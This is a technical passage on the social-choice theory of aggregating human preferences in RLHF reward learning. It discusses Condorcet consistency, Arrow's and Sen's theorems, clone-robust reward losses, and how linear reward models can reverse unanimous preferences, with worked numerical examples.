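Learned preference models are never exact, so it matters which errors the guarantees can survive. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study this by replacing each share *t* in the game with some function Ψ(*t*). They prove that the unpenalised game is Condorcet consistent exactly when

$$\Psi(t) \ge \Psi(\tfrac12) \;\text{ for } t \ge \tfrac12, \qquad \Psi(t) < \Psi(\tfrac12) \;\text{ for } t < \tfrac12$$

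The preference model can therefore be badly wrong about the size of a majority as long as it is right about which side is larger.

The policy is guaranteed to stay within the Smith set only if Ψ also treats the two sides of a comparison symmetrically. If Ψ is continuous at ½, this means that Ψ(*t*) + Ψ(1 − *t*) = 2Ψ(½) for every share *t*. A preference model's estimates for *y* over *z* and *z* over *y* must therefore add up to one. Shi and colleagues warn that several preference models in use do not ensure this. A developer can fix it by running the model in both orders and averaging, which doubles the computation.

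These guarantees limit which responses may appear, but leave a lot of freedom over how often each one appears. For the nine annotators, using log-odds as payoffs gives A 58%, B 10% and C 32%, which is close to the maximal lottery. Counting every majority win equally gives each response a third. Both methods satisfy Condorcet and Smith consistency, so those axioms alone can't justify giving A exactly 5/9.

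Shi and colleagues also prove that the game cannot in general reproduce a chosen mix of responses, such as the proportional split that Xiao and colleagues favour. If 60% of annotators prefer one of two responses, any Condorcet-consistent game gives that response every time. More generally, their theorem rules out every smooth payoff that depends only on the ratio between the two responses' target probabilities. A payoff that also depends on the total number of possible responses can avoid this limit, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown.

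The theorem doesn't cover games with a penalty, but adding one to ordinary Nash learning doesn't fully solve the problem. With two responses and a reference policy that gives them equal probability, reproducing a 60–40 split takes a β of about 0.25, while a 90–10 split takes about 0.18, so no single value of β reproduces both.

### Near-duplicates and the use of chance

Exact copies of a response split its probability in a maximal lottery and leave the other responses' probabilities unchanged, but near-duplicates can change them when a contest is close. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer A to B, so the lottery always picks A. The developer then adds A′, a light rewording of A. Annotators prefer A′ to A by 52% to 48%, but they prefer B to A′ by 51% to 49%. The three responses now form a cycle, and the lottery gives A and A′ 25% each and B 50%. The rewording lowered the answer's share against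 B by only two percentage points, but adding it cut the answer's total probability, across both wordings, from 100% to 50%. Such a small difference would matter much less with clearer majorities.

A lottery may also give two people opposite advice on the same question, with no reason for the difference except the draw. That seems hard to defend when the question is about a medicine or someone's legal rights. Whichever response the lottery draws from a cycle, a majority would have preferred another. Seven of the nine annotators prefer B to C, for example, but the lottery produces C a third of the time.

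A defender of lotteries can reply that any fixed choice has the same problem and leaves the same people dissatisfied every time. A coin toss settles an election once, but a language model answers the same question many times, so its probabilities become actual frequencies and different groups get their way on different occasions.

The argument for taking turns depends on why annotators disagree. On a factual question, Condorcet's theory of independent errors supports the Kemeny ranking of A, B, C, which overrides the 5–4 majority for C over A because the narrowest majority is the most likely to be mistaken. If the annotators want different things, that majority reflects real preferences just as the other two do.

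Unlike an election with a fixed list of candidates, a language model can also add a candidate by writing a new response, such as an answer that explains the three positions. If most annotators prefer this answer to each of the others, it is a Condorcet winner and the lottery will always choose it.

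## Independence from other options: Arrow's theorem and near-duplicate responses

In the running example, three of the five annotators prefer A and two prefer B, so A gets the higher reward if the training data contain only those two responses. If the data also contain C, B gets the higher reward, although no annotator has changed their preference between A and B. The fitted reward gap goes from 0.41 in A's favour to 0.31 in B's.

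Reward learning therefore violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the collective order of two responses to depend only on how people compare those two. The example tests this by adding a response. The classical version keeps the responses fixed and changes people's rankings. If no one changes their order of A and B, the collective order of A and B must not change either. Reward learning also fails this version. Suppose the two annotators who rank B, C, A switch to B, A, C. They still prefer B to A, but A now has 8 Borda points to B's 7 and comes first.

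(Economists use the same name for a property of individual choosers, whose odds of picking one option over another don't depend on what else is on offer. The Bradley–Terry formula has that property. A ranking fitted to many people's choices needn't be independent in the sense used here.)

C changes the result even though all five annotators prefer B to it. *The River Method* (Döring, Brill and Heitzig, 2025) discusses a weaker requirement, independence of Pareto-dominated alternatives, under which adding a response must have no effect only if everyone ranks it below the same existing response. Reward learning fails this requirement too. When a voting method fails it, someone can influence the vote by proposing options that nobody would choose.

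A defender of Borda can reply that C is relevant because two annotators place it between B and A, which suggests that they dislike A more than if they had placed it directly behind B. Borda meets the modified independence condition in *Aggregation*, which lets the choice between two options depend on how each person orders them and how many other options that person places between them. This is sensible if the number of options in between measures strength of preference, but in reward learning that number also depends on which responses the language model happened to generate.

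### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that independence is incompatible with a few other requirements that look harmless. In the version now in common use, there are five:

1. Unrestricted preferences: the rule returns a result for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one response to another, the preferred response ranks higher.
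3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives.
4. No dictator: there is no annotator whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
5. A ranking as output: the result compares every pair of responses and contains no cycles, though it may contain ties.

With at least three responses and two annotators, no rule meets all five conditions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that Arrow's original paper used two other conditions instead of Pareto efficiency, and that the familiar version comes from the second edition of his book.

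The proof shows how the requirements conflict. A group of annotators is decisive if the collective ranking puts one response above another whenever everyone in the group does. By Pareto efficiency, all the annotators together are decisive. The proof takes any decisive group and splits it into two parts. The first part ranks A, B, C, the second ranks B, C, A, and everyone outside the group ranks C, A, B. These three rankings produced the cycle in the previous section.

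- The whole group prefers B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C.
- If the ranking also puts A above C, the first part has prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers C to A.
- If it does not, then B is above C and C is at least level with A, so B is above A. The second part has prevailed alone, because everyone else prefers A to B.

In both cases, a smaller group has overruled everyone else on one pair. By independence, it will do so whenever opinions on that pair divide in the same way. Pareto efficiency and the absence of cycles then extend its power to all pairs. The smaller group is therefore decisive, and one can keep splitting it in this way until a single person remains.

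### Do the premises fit reward learning?

Suppose the developer knows every pairwise share and each response can have any score. Arrow's last premise then holds automatically, because sorting numerical scores always gives a ranking. But users see only the policy's output, and producing it requires a probability for each response, not a ranking. Asking for a single winner would not help because, as Conitzer and colleagues point out, a similar theorem covers rules that only choose winners.

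Pooling many annotators' labels also avoids a dictator. The exception is the reward model described earlier, which would copy one annotator's ranking because it is fitted to a single InstructGPT prompt. It would satisfy Pareto efficiency and independence by making that annotator a dictator, which is the only way Arrow's theorem allows. A reward model trained on many prompts learns from other annotators too, and it violates independence again.

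Pareto efficiency holds as long as scores are unconstrained, because a response that everyone prefers to another also has a higher Borda score. The next section covers reward models with constrained scores.

Training accepts any combination of preferences, so the first premise holds formally. Only data can show whether real annotators supply the troublesome combinations. An and Du observe that classical results typically concern the worst case and do not account for how real preferences are distributed. When the pairwise shares fit the Bradley–Terry model, the scores order each pair as the majority does. Adding a third response then does not change that order, so independence holds.

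Reward learning therefore gives up the independence requirement. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* reaches the same conclusion and treats the failure as a consequence of an impossibility result rather than a bug to fix. This is too generous to the standard method. Arrow's theorem means that every rule meeting the other four requirements must violate independence for some preferences, but a particular violation may still be avoidable. In the five-annotator example, the majorities form a ranking, and training on majority labels puts A above B with or without C.

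Liu and colleagues point out that Arrow's theorem is also separate from the previous section's result that no reward function can agree with every majority in a cycle.

### Does the theorem rule out universal alignment?

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no unique voting rule lets developers train a model through RLHF while treating all annotators equally. His stronger conclusion, that RLHF cannot align a model with everyone, rests instead on a theorem by Amartya Sen.

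The first conclusion is right in practice, since developers do have to choose among rules, but Arrow's theorem isn't about equal treatment. Borda gives every annotator the same weight and still violates independence. Mishra himself notes that the "no dictator" condition is weak, because a rule that gave all the power to two people would satisfy it.

Sen's theorem concerns personal rights. It requires Pareto efficiency and also gives at least two people the final say over some pair of options that is their private business. *Aggregation* retells Sen's example of two people, Prude and Lewd, and one controversial book:

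- Prude would most like nobody to read it, and would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it.
- Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

Prude's right over his own reading rules out making him read the book, and Lewd's right over his own reading rules out the outcome where nobody reads it. That leaves Lewd reading it, but both of them would rather Prude did, so no outcome respects both rights and their shared preference.

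Mishra's own example, about what a model should say about a political party, doesn't produce this conflict. One annotator ranks "it's complicated" first, "it is fascist" second and "it is not fascist" third. The other ranks "it is not fascist" first, "it's complicated" second and "it is fascist" third. Mishra gives the second annotator the final say on both pairs of answers that Mishra considers, and "it is not fascist" then meets all the conditions.

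Sen's theorem is still correct, but it supports less than Mishra claims. It shows that for any rule, some combination of preferences makes rights and Pareto efficiency conflict. Mishra concludes that any model built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, but that would require such a conflict to occur in every population and affect every user. The theorem also applies to any method of collective choice, so it isn't specific to RLHF. Universal alignment is impossible if it means that one response satisfies people who want incompatible responses, but this follows from the definition, without Sen's theorem.

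His recommendations are reasonable even without the theorems. He wants developers to publish their voting rules and to build models for narrower groups of users. People within a narrow group can also disagree, so building models for narrower groups reduces the aggregation problem but doesn't remove it.

### Ways around the theorem

A developer who wants to keep independence has to drop another premise. One option is to assume that preferences have some structure. In the earlier example of a risky hobby, the responses run from a direct answer (A) through an answer with warnings (B) to a refusal (C). Preferences are single-peaked if each annotator has a favourite point on such a scale and, on each side of it, likes responses less the further away they are. With an odd number of annotators, the majority preferences then always form a ranking, and that ranking meets Arrow's other conditions.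 The five annotators have single-peaked preferences, so this solution would work for them, but ordinary reward learning doesn't use it because it follows Borda. The restriction is also hard to justify for most text, since responses differ in tone, length and accuracy as well as caution.

A second option is to have annotators rate responses on a common scale, which gives more information than a ranking. A developer could then add up the ratings, and the order of any two responses would depend only on their own ratings. This works only if annotators don't adjust the scale to the responses being compared. If everyone gives 100 to the best available response and 0 to the worst, adding a response can change the ratings of the others.

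Maximal lotteries return a probability for each option instead of a ranking. A developer can also keep rankings without seeking one that serves everybody. Halpern and colleagues survey methods that fit several reward models to different groups, then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or sample from the mixture. Other methods estimate an individual user's reward from a handful of comparisons. The survey also reports calls to limit personalisation because it may reinforce the views people already hold.

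Using separate models for different users doesn't settle questions where people care about what others receive. Someone who doesn't want strangers to get bomb-making instructions gains nothing from a personal model that withholds them. Such questions need one policy for all users, so people's preferences still have to be aggregated.

### Near-duplicates

Adding a response that only slightly rewords an existing one is the weakest reason for a ranking to change. Suppose that of ten annotators, five rank A over B over C, three rank B over C over A, and two rank C over A over B. The language model then generates C′, a rewording of C. Annotators split evenly between C and C′ and otherwise treat them alike.

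| Borda points | A | B | C | C′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 12 | 11 | 7 | – |
| With the copy | 17 | 19 | 12 | 12 |

Eight annotators prefer B to C, but only five prefer A to C, so each additional version of C adds 8 points to B and 5 to A. A's fitted reward is about 0.14 above B's with one version of C and about 0.21 below it with two. The choice between A and B therefore depends on how many versions of C the model generated.

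With majority labels, near-duplicates can still reverse the ranking of A and B, but it takes more of them. If a tie counts as half a win, A leads B by 1.5 wins to 1 with one version of C, the two are level with two versions, and B leads with three.

Some voting rules are immune to exact clones. Candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes which outsider wins or whether the winner comes from the group. Döring and colleagues list several such rules, including Ranked Pairs, which accepts majority preferences in order of size and skips any that would complete a cycle. For the ten annotators, it accepts B over C (8–2), then A over B (7–3), and puts A first. The copy adds another 8–2 win for B but doesn't affect A's win over B. These rules need reliable majority margins for every pair, which training data rarely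 provide.

Exact copies are easy to find and merge before training, but near-copies are harder, and sampling produces them constantly. Halpern and colleagues explain that a language model concentrates its probability on a few kinds of answer to a given prompt. A sample therefore contains several versions of the same substantive answer that differ in wording, order or length. The number of versions depends more on the sampling and filtering than on anyone's preferences.

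### A loss that discounts near-duplicates

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turned this concern into a formal requirement. They represent each response as a point in space, using for example an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Approximate clones are points that lie very close together and that annotators value almost equally. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any set of responses and any tolerance δ, adding a sufficiently close copy of one response has two results:

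- The copy and the original get rewards within δ of each other.
- The rewards of all the existing responses change by at most δ.

The definition assumes that the data show the true pairwise shares. It is stricter than the classical requirement because it applies to every reward, not just to which response wins. The standard fit with a penalty on large scores meets the first condition, since near-copies have nearly the same Borda score. It fails the second, as the example with ten annotators shows.

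Their remedy is to weight each response *y* by *w(y)*, the fraction of a chosen space that lies closer to *y* than to any other response in the data. In their example, the space is a unit square, and responses at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response and its copy get 0.025 and 0.395, for a total of 0.42, up from 0.375 for the original alone. If every response counted equally, adding the copy would have raised that share from a third to a half.

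The weights enter the Bradley–Terry loss as follows:

$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{y} w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

The resulting ranking follows a weighted Borda score, in which a win against *z* counts in proportion to *w(z)*. Suppose A, B and C each have a weight of one third, and C′ takes half of C's weight when it is added. For the ten annotators, A then scores 0.567 and B scores 0.533 both before and after C′ is added, counting a response as tied with itself. If all weights are equal, the method gives the same result as the standard fit.

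Procaccia and colleagues prove that this loss is robust to approximate clones if each annotator's reward changes at most in proportion to the distance between responses. How close a copy must be depends on the responses already in the set. In their proof, the allowed distance shrinks with the square of the permitted change in rewards, so halving that change requires a copy four times as close. The theorem also assumes that the preference shares are known for every pair and that each response's score can be set independently.

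They tested the method on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions focused on food, art or romance and simulated three types of annotator, who made up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, which are near-duplicates of the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons, and they averaged the results over 20 training runs. With the standard loss, adding the restaurant descriptions changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. With the weighted loss, the average reward for each of the three topics was roughly the same in both datasets.

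The experiment shows that the method can work with neural networks and with responses that each appear in only one comparison, which the theory doesn't cover. It gives little evidence about how often the problem occurs, because the researchers gave the three types preferences that form a cycle, and the switch from romance to art already follows from the Borda arithmetic. They acknowledge not knowing how common clones are in real data.

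### Who decides what counts as similar

The weighted loss makes rewards depend less on the sample and more on the developer's choice of embedding, distance and space. "Take this with alcohol" and "Don't take this with alcohol" may be close together in an embedding, yet annotators would value them very differently. The theorem's assumption then fails, and the method discounts two opposite answers as if they were duplicates. Conversely, a short answer and a long one with the same content may be far apart in the embedding and get no discount.

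The choice of space matters even when there are no duplicates. In the five-annotator example, the weights act as the sampling frequencies did earlier, so B comes first only if C has more than a fifth of the total weight. A developer whose space has a lot of room around refusals would see the answer with warnings ranked first, while one whose space has less room there would see the direct answer ranked first. The loss is therefore robust to clones but not independent of irrelevant alternatives.

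The Paris experiment mainly used a unit cube with as many dimensions as the processed embeddings, up to 1,500. Procaccia and colleagues concede that many points in such a cube may not correspond to reasonable answers. They obtained similar results with a space closer to the observed responses, but tried only these two spaces.

Other researchers have studied the weighting problem separately from reward learning. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025), which concerns redundant benchmarks, shows that the requirements can conflict. One strong form of protection against clones forces a method to give very different weights to individual points in nearly identical sets. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) builds weights from graphs that link items within a given distance of each other, and combines the results over a range of distances. This needs no surrounding space,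 so the developer has one less choice to make, but must still choose a distance measure and the largest distance at which two items can count as similar.

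## Pareto efficiency: how a reward model can reverse a unanimous preference

Pareto efficiency is the easiest of Arrow's conditions to accept, since it applies only when every annotator prefers one response to another. Halpern and colleagues call unanimity the strongest possible signal of consensus and note that every standard voting rule satisfies the condition. Reward learning also satisfies it if each response can have any score, independent of the others, but a reward model that shares parameters across responses can reverse a preference that everyone holds.

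### When every response has its own score

Suppose everyone prefers *y* to *z*. Anyone who prefers *z* to a third response *w* must also prefer *y* to *w*, so the share of people who prefer *y* to *w* is at least as large as the share who prefer *z* to *w*. Since *y* also beats *z* unanimously, it has the higher Borda score and the higher fitted reward.

This reasoning assumes that each annotator's answers form a ranking, so it can fail for an AI judge with circular preferences. Suppose the only judge prefers *y* to *z*, *z* to each of three other responses, and each of those three to *y*. Then *z* has three wins and *y* has one, so the fit ranks *z* above *y* even though the judge prefers *y*.

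The reasoning also assumes one free number per response, which a neural network with shared parameters doesn't have.

### The linear model

Ge and colleagues study the simplest reward model with shared parameters. Each response *y* has a known list of *d* numerical features, φ(*y*), and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y) = \theta_1 \phi_1(y) + \dots + \theta_d \phi_d(y)$$

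Training sets only the weights θ. This matches a reward model built by freezing a language model and training one final layer on its internal representation of each response.

A ranking is feasible if some weight vector produces it without ties. Often, most rankings are infeasible. With a single feature and three responses with values 0, 1 and 2, a positive weight ranks the responses from highest value to lowest, and a negative weight ranks them from lowest to highest. The other four rankings are infeasible, including the two that put the middle response first.

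More features make more rankings feasible. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) shows that every ranking is feasible if the number of responses is at most *d* + 1 and their features have no accidental alignments. A large language model represents a text with thousands of numbers, so any ranking of the responses to one prompt would usually be feasible. But the same weights have to score the responses to all prompts, and a dataset like InstructGPT's contains far more responses than features.

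Ge and colleagues call this setting linear social choice. They assume that each annotator's ranking is feasible, as if every annotator had a personal weight vector. The reward model can therefore represent any single annotator's ranking, and the failures that follow occur despite this.

### A unanimous preference reversed

Ge and colleagues prove that training a linear reward model can violate both Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency, the requirement to return the majority ranking when there is one. The theorem covers every strictly convex loss, and every convex loss that never decreases as the rejected response's reward rises relative to the chosen one's, such as the logistic loss. The only other condition is that equal rewards for the two responses must not give the lowest possible loss.

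Their construction starts with three responses and two features:

$$a = (2, 1), \qquad b = (1, 1), \qquad c = (0, 0)$$

Suppose 80% of annotators rank *a* over *b* over *c*, and the other 20% rank them the opposite way. *b* loses to *a* by the same margin as it beats *c*, so the logistic fit places it exactly halfway between them. If *t* is the gap between neighbours, *a*'s predicted shares must add up to its actual shares of 0.8 and 0.8:

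$$\sigma(t) + \sigma(2t) = 1.6$$

This gives *t* ≈ 0.97, so the fitted scores are 1.94, 0.97 and 0. The first features of the three responses are 2, 1 and 0, so the fit can reach these scores with the weights (0.97, 0), which ignore the second feature.

The next step adds a slightly shifted copy of each response. With a small shift ε and a number δ between 0 and 1, the copies are

$$a' = a + (-\varepsilon, 0), \qquad b' = b + (-\varepsilon, 0), \qquad c' = c + (-\varepsilon, \delta\varepsilon)$$

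The larger group now ranks *a*, *a′*, *b*, *b′*, *c′*, *c*, and the smaller group ranks *c′*, *c*, *b′*, *b*, *a′*, *a*. Everyone prefers *c′* to *c*, and the groups disagree about every other pair.

If ε were zero, each copy would be identical to its original. Every comparison among *a*, *b* and *c* would appear four times, and the comparisons between a response and its own copy would add only a constant to the loss, so the best weights would still be (0.97, 0). As ε shrinks to zero, the fitted weights therefore approach (0.97, 0), which give *c′* a lower score than *c* because *c′* has a slightly smaller first feature.

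The shift doesn't have to be tiny. Fitting the weights numerically with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5 gives about (0.93, 0.08):

| Response | Features | Score for the 80%, weights (1, 3) | Score for the 20%, weights (−1, 0) | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 1.94 |
| *a′* | (1.9, 1) | 4.9 | −1.9 | 1.85 |
| *b* | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 1.01 |
| *b′* | (0.9, 1) | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.92 |
| *c′* | (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.09 |
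| *c* | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth columns show that both groups' rankings are feasible. The published proof gives the larger group the weights (1, 1), but under these weights *c′* would score −(1 − δ)ε, below *c*. This looks like a sign error, and using the weights (1, 3) with δ = 0.5 fixes it. Nasipuri and colleagues also report that the proof contains an incorrect weight vector and that the result holds once it is corrected.

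The example also violates pairwise majority consistency, because training doesn't return the larger group's ranking even though it is the majority ranking and is feasible. The reversal comes from the shared weights. If each response had its own free score, training would return exactly the majority ranking, with *c′* (Borda score 0.36) above *c* (0.16).

### Why the fit gets an easy pair wrong

The two groups prefer *c′* to *c* for different reasons. The larger group cares most about the second feature, which is slightly higher in *c′*. The smaller group wants the first feature to be low, and it is slightly lower in *c′*. When training pools their judgments, the larger group outvotes the smaller one on the first feature. The learned reward then gives almost no weight to the second feature, because the first feature alone gives the ideal spacing for *a*, *b* and *c*.

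Any sum of the groups' weight vectors, in positive proportions, would have avoided the reversal, because both vectors score *c′* higher. More generally, suppose annotators agree about at least some possible pairs of responses. Farkas's lemma, a standard result in linear algebra, then implies that a linear reward preserves every unanimous preference, including those about responses not yet written, exactly when its weights are a nonnegative, nonzero combination of the annotators' weights. Ordinary training doesn't restrict the reward to such combinations, because it uses only comparisons and fits the reward to predict them.

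Predicting the pair *c′* and *c* correctly barely reduces the loss on that pair. To score *c′* at least as high as *c*, the second weight would have to be at least twice the first. When ε is very small, the best weights that satisfy this condition add about 0.17 to the loss on the other pairs. At ε = 0.1, the error on *c′* and *c* adds only about 0.05 more to the loss than a tie would, and this difference goes to zero as ε does.

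Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, describe this as a limited budget. Where annotators disagree, large score gaps increase the training loss because some annotators prefer the lower-scored response. This keeps the weights small, and training uses them mainly to fit comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features. They also give an example in which a fixed limit on the length of the weight vector causes a reversal with only one annotator. Developers who penalise large weights during training impose a similar limit deliberately.

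Large groups of annotators seldom agree unanimously. If 95% of a population prefers one response to another, forty randomly chosen annotators will all agree only 13% of the time. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore find the axiom more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in constitutional AI. If one principle is helpfulness and another is low toxicity, a reversal means that the reward model gives the higher score to an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic, which no trade-off between the two principles could justify.

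### Majority labels keep one axiom and lose the other

Training a linear reward on majority labels satisfies pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto efficiency. It satisfies majority consistency because scaling up any weights that produce the majority ranking brings the loss arbitrarily close to its lower limit, while every other ranking gets at least one pair wrong.

Changing the loss function would not restore Pareto efficiency. Ge and colleagues prove that no rule can guarantee Pareto efficiency in the linear model if it uses only the majority's preference between each pair of responses. Without the linear restriction, Copeland's rule, which counts majority wins, is Pareto efficient and uses only the same information.

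The proof uses nine responses, each with four features. Eight responses have one feature equal to 1 or −1 and the others equal to 0. The ninth, *c\**, has all four features equal to 1/5. Each profile has five annotators, and majorities prefer *c\** to each of the other eight responses.

No linear reward can put *c\** first. Its score is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, which is at most four-fifths of the largest absolute weight. Whatever weights the rule chooses, one of the other eight responses, *y*, has a score equal to that largest absolute weight and so ranks above *c\**.

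For each possible *y*, Ge and colleagues construct a profile with the same majorities in which all five annotators prefer *c\** to *y*. A rule that uses only the majorities gives the same ranking for all these profiles. That ranking must place some *y* above *c\**, but in the profile constructed for that *y*, all five annotators prefer *c\**.

Kemeny's rule has the same weakness when the reward model cannot represent every ranking. Ge and colleagues show that, among the rankings such a model can represent, the one that contradicts the fewest judgments can reverse a unanimous preference. This also limits the Soft Kemeny loss described earlier, which approximates that ranking.

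### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto

Ge and colleagues' solution is to build the ranking directly, without minimising a loss. They call the method leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality:

1. List all unanimous pairs and count each response's majority wins.
2. Take the response with the most wins. Check whether any weight vector ranks it first while keeping every unanimous pair in the right order. If none does, try the response with the next most wins, and so on.
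3. Fix the response that passes in first place. Fill second place in the same way from the remaining responses, then third place, until the ranking is complete.

Each check is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. It looks for weights that satisfy

$$\theta \cdot \big(\phi(y) - \phi(z)\big) \ge 1$$

for every pair in which *y* has to rank above *z*. The 1 on the right-hand side could be any positive number, because multiplying the weights by a constant enlarges all the gaps. In the six-response example with ε = 0.1, the weights (10, 40) meet every requirement of the majority ranking, so the method returns that ranking with *c′* above *c*.

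The method satisfies Pareto efficiency by design. It also satisfies pairwise majority consistency, because it returns the Copeland ranking whenever that ranking is feasible. It ranks a response first if more than half of the annotators do. Moving the winning response up in an annotator's ranking never makes it lose. The method cannot always put a Condorcet winner first, since some responses, like *c\**, can never be first under a linear reward. It also fails separability, as Copeland does, so two datasets that give the same ranking separately can give a different one when merged.

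The method needs only the majority's choice in each pair and the list of unanimous pairs, not anyone's complete ranking. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating both from samples, but unanimity is hard to establish that way. If a population is split 80–20 on a pair, five randomly chosen annotators will all side with the majority 33% of the time. Treating such a pair as unanimous turns a strong majority into a constraint that nothing can override.

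Another difficulty is that the method determines only a ranking of the responses in the data, and many weight vectors produce that ranking. In the example, both (10, 40) and (10, 400) work. But given two new responses with features (5, 0) and (0, 1), (10, 40) scores the first higher and (10, 400) scores the second higher. Reward models are mainly used to score new responses, and the axioms don't help to choose between these weights. Ge and colleagues say that their results are theoretical and they did not aim to outperform existing training methods.

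### More flexible rewards

Hollender and Kraiczy show that making the reward model more flexible doesn't solve this problem in general. They keep the annotators linear but let the reward be any polynomial of the features up to a fixed degree. For every degree, they find responses and annotators for which the logistic fit violates both Pareto efficiency and pairwise majority consistency, even with only three annotators and two features.

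Their construction places the responses so that only one polynomial of the permitted degree reaches the best possible scores, and that polynomial ranks one pair against the unanimous preference. The construction uses *k*(*k* + 1) + 2 responses for degree *k*, so 4 for a linear reward, 8 for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. They prove a similar Pareto result for small neural networks with one hidden layer, for any fixed width of at least two, if the parameters have a suitable limit. The number of responses in that construction grows with the cube of the width.

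A more flexible model therefore helps with any given dataset, but every model of a fixed size in these families fails on some larger dataset. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture, but haven't proved, that the result extends to deeper networks on top of frozen features and to transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

### Changing the comparisons

Hollender and Kraiczy get a positive result by changing the data instead. A linear annotator's choice between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between their features, but the length of that difference affects how much the comparison matters in training. Suppose the comparisons cover all directions uniformly, every difference has length 1, and at least two annotators have different directions of preference. Training with the logistic loss then satisfies Pareto efficiency, even for pairs that never appear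 in the data.

The proof relies on symmetry. With such even coverage, each annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of the fitted weight vector and its angle to that annotator's own vector. If the fitted vector reversed a unanimous preference, rotating it could reduce its angle to every annotator's vector without changing its length. That would lower every annotator's contribution, so the fitted vector could not have minimized the loss.

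Both assumptions about the data matter. Hollender and Kraiczy show that Pareto efficiency can fail if the directions are uniform but the lengths vary. A developer can easily make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its own length before computing the loss. In the six-response example, this alone fixes the problem. As ε shrinks, the fitted weights then approach about (0.79, 1.81), which score *c′* above *c*. But if comparisons between versions of *a* and versions of *b* made up most of the data, *c* would again score higher than *c′*.

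Covering the directions evenly is much harder when there are thousands of features. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting the existing comparisons or collecting new ones, but they don't yet have a bound on how many comparisons a developer would need. Uniformity also depends on how the features are scaled. Doubling one feature makes a uniform dataset non-uniform, even though the set of possible linear rewards stays the same.

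Pairwise majority consistency can still fail with uniform data. Hollender and Kraiczy claimed more broadly in the conference abstract of *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that uniform coverage recovers "the axiomatic guarantees". The later text proves this for Pareto efficiency and disproves it for pairwise majority consistency. They doubt that the majority requirement is desirable here. If annotators fall into two groups, the reward must follow the larger group entirely, even at 51%, and switch completely when the other group becomes the majority. Training on uniform data can instead produce a compromise between the two groups.

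### Allowing exceptions to the linear rule

Nasipuri and colleagues take the features and comparisons as given and ask how far the reward has to depart from a linear one to meet the axioms. They add a separate correction to each response's score, which they call slack:

$$r(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y) + s_y$$

In the earlier example with one feature, a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for the middle response would put it first. A linear program chooses the weights and corrections to minimize the total correction while keeping every unanimous pair in order by a fixed minimum gap. It does the same for the majority pairs, after dropping enough of them to break any cycles. The program always has a solution, even when no linear reward can satisfy all the unanimous pairs, whereas leximax Copeland returns nothing in that case. Leximax Copeland may also need about two million linear programs for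 2,000 responses, while the slack method needs one.

The corrections exist only for responses in the data, so a deployed model has to rely on the weights alone. Minimising the total correction doesn't always give the best weights. In one of Nasipuri and colleagues' examples, it gives weights that get four of six pairs wrong, when others would get only two wrong. Their second program therefore also penalises the weights for each pair they fail to order by the minimum gap.

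They tested both programs on data from the Habermas Machine, in which groups of five people each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. Each trial used 500 topics, or 2,000 statements, with 768 frozen features per statement. The table shows how often the weights alone reversed a pair:

| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority pairs reversed | All pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
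| Linear Bradley–Terry | 2.24% | 22.71% | 17.51% |
| Smallest total correction | 0.65% | 1.91% | 1.59% |
| With the added penalty | 0.44% | 1.72% | 1.39% |

These averages imply that about a quarter of the pairs were unanimous. In a typical trial, the linear Bradley–Terry fit therefore reversed about 17 of roughly 760 unanimous pairs, and the best alternative reversed about 3. Such reversals occur with real preferences, though not often in these data.

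The comparison favours the new programs because Nasipuri and colleagues counted errors on the same pairs they had used to fit the programs' weights. A method that directly minimises such errors should do well on those pairs, particularly with 768 adjustable weights. The results don't show that its weights would order new statements better. The Bradley–Terry fit also has a different aim, which is to predict the share of people who prefer each response, and it can rank a pair against a narrow majority if that makes its other predictions more accurate.

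### When training also changes the features

Halpern and colleagues point out that developers often train the features together with the final layer, and describe the linear model as a convenient special case. This is a serious objection to applying Ge and colleagues' theorem directly to large reward models. In the six-response example, a network that could move *c′* relative to *c* would correct the mistake and lower its loss. A network flexible enough to give every training response its own score could reach the unrestricted fit, which respects every unanimous preference in the training data.

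Training the features doesn't guarantee that a reward model will respect a unanimous preference. The neural networks in Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem train their hidden layer, which supplies the features for the final layer, and can still reverse such a preference. But the theorem covers small networks and carefully placed responses, so it doesn't show that large models often fail.

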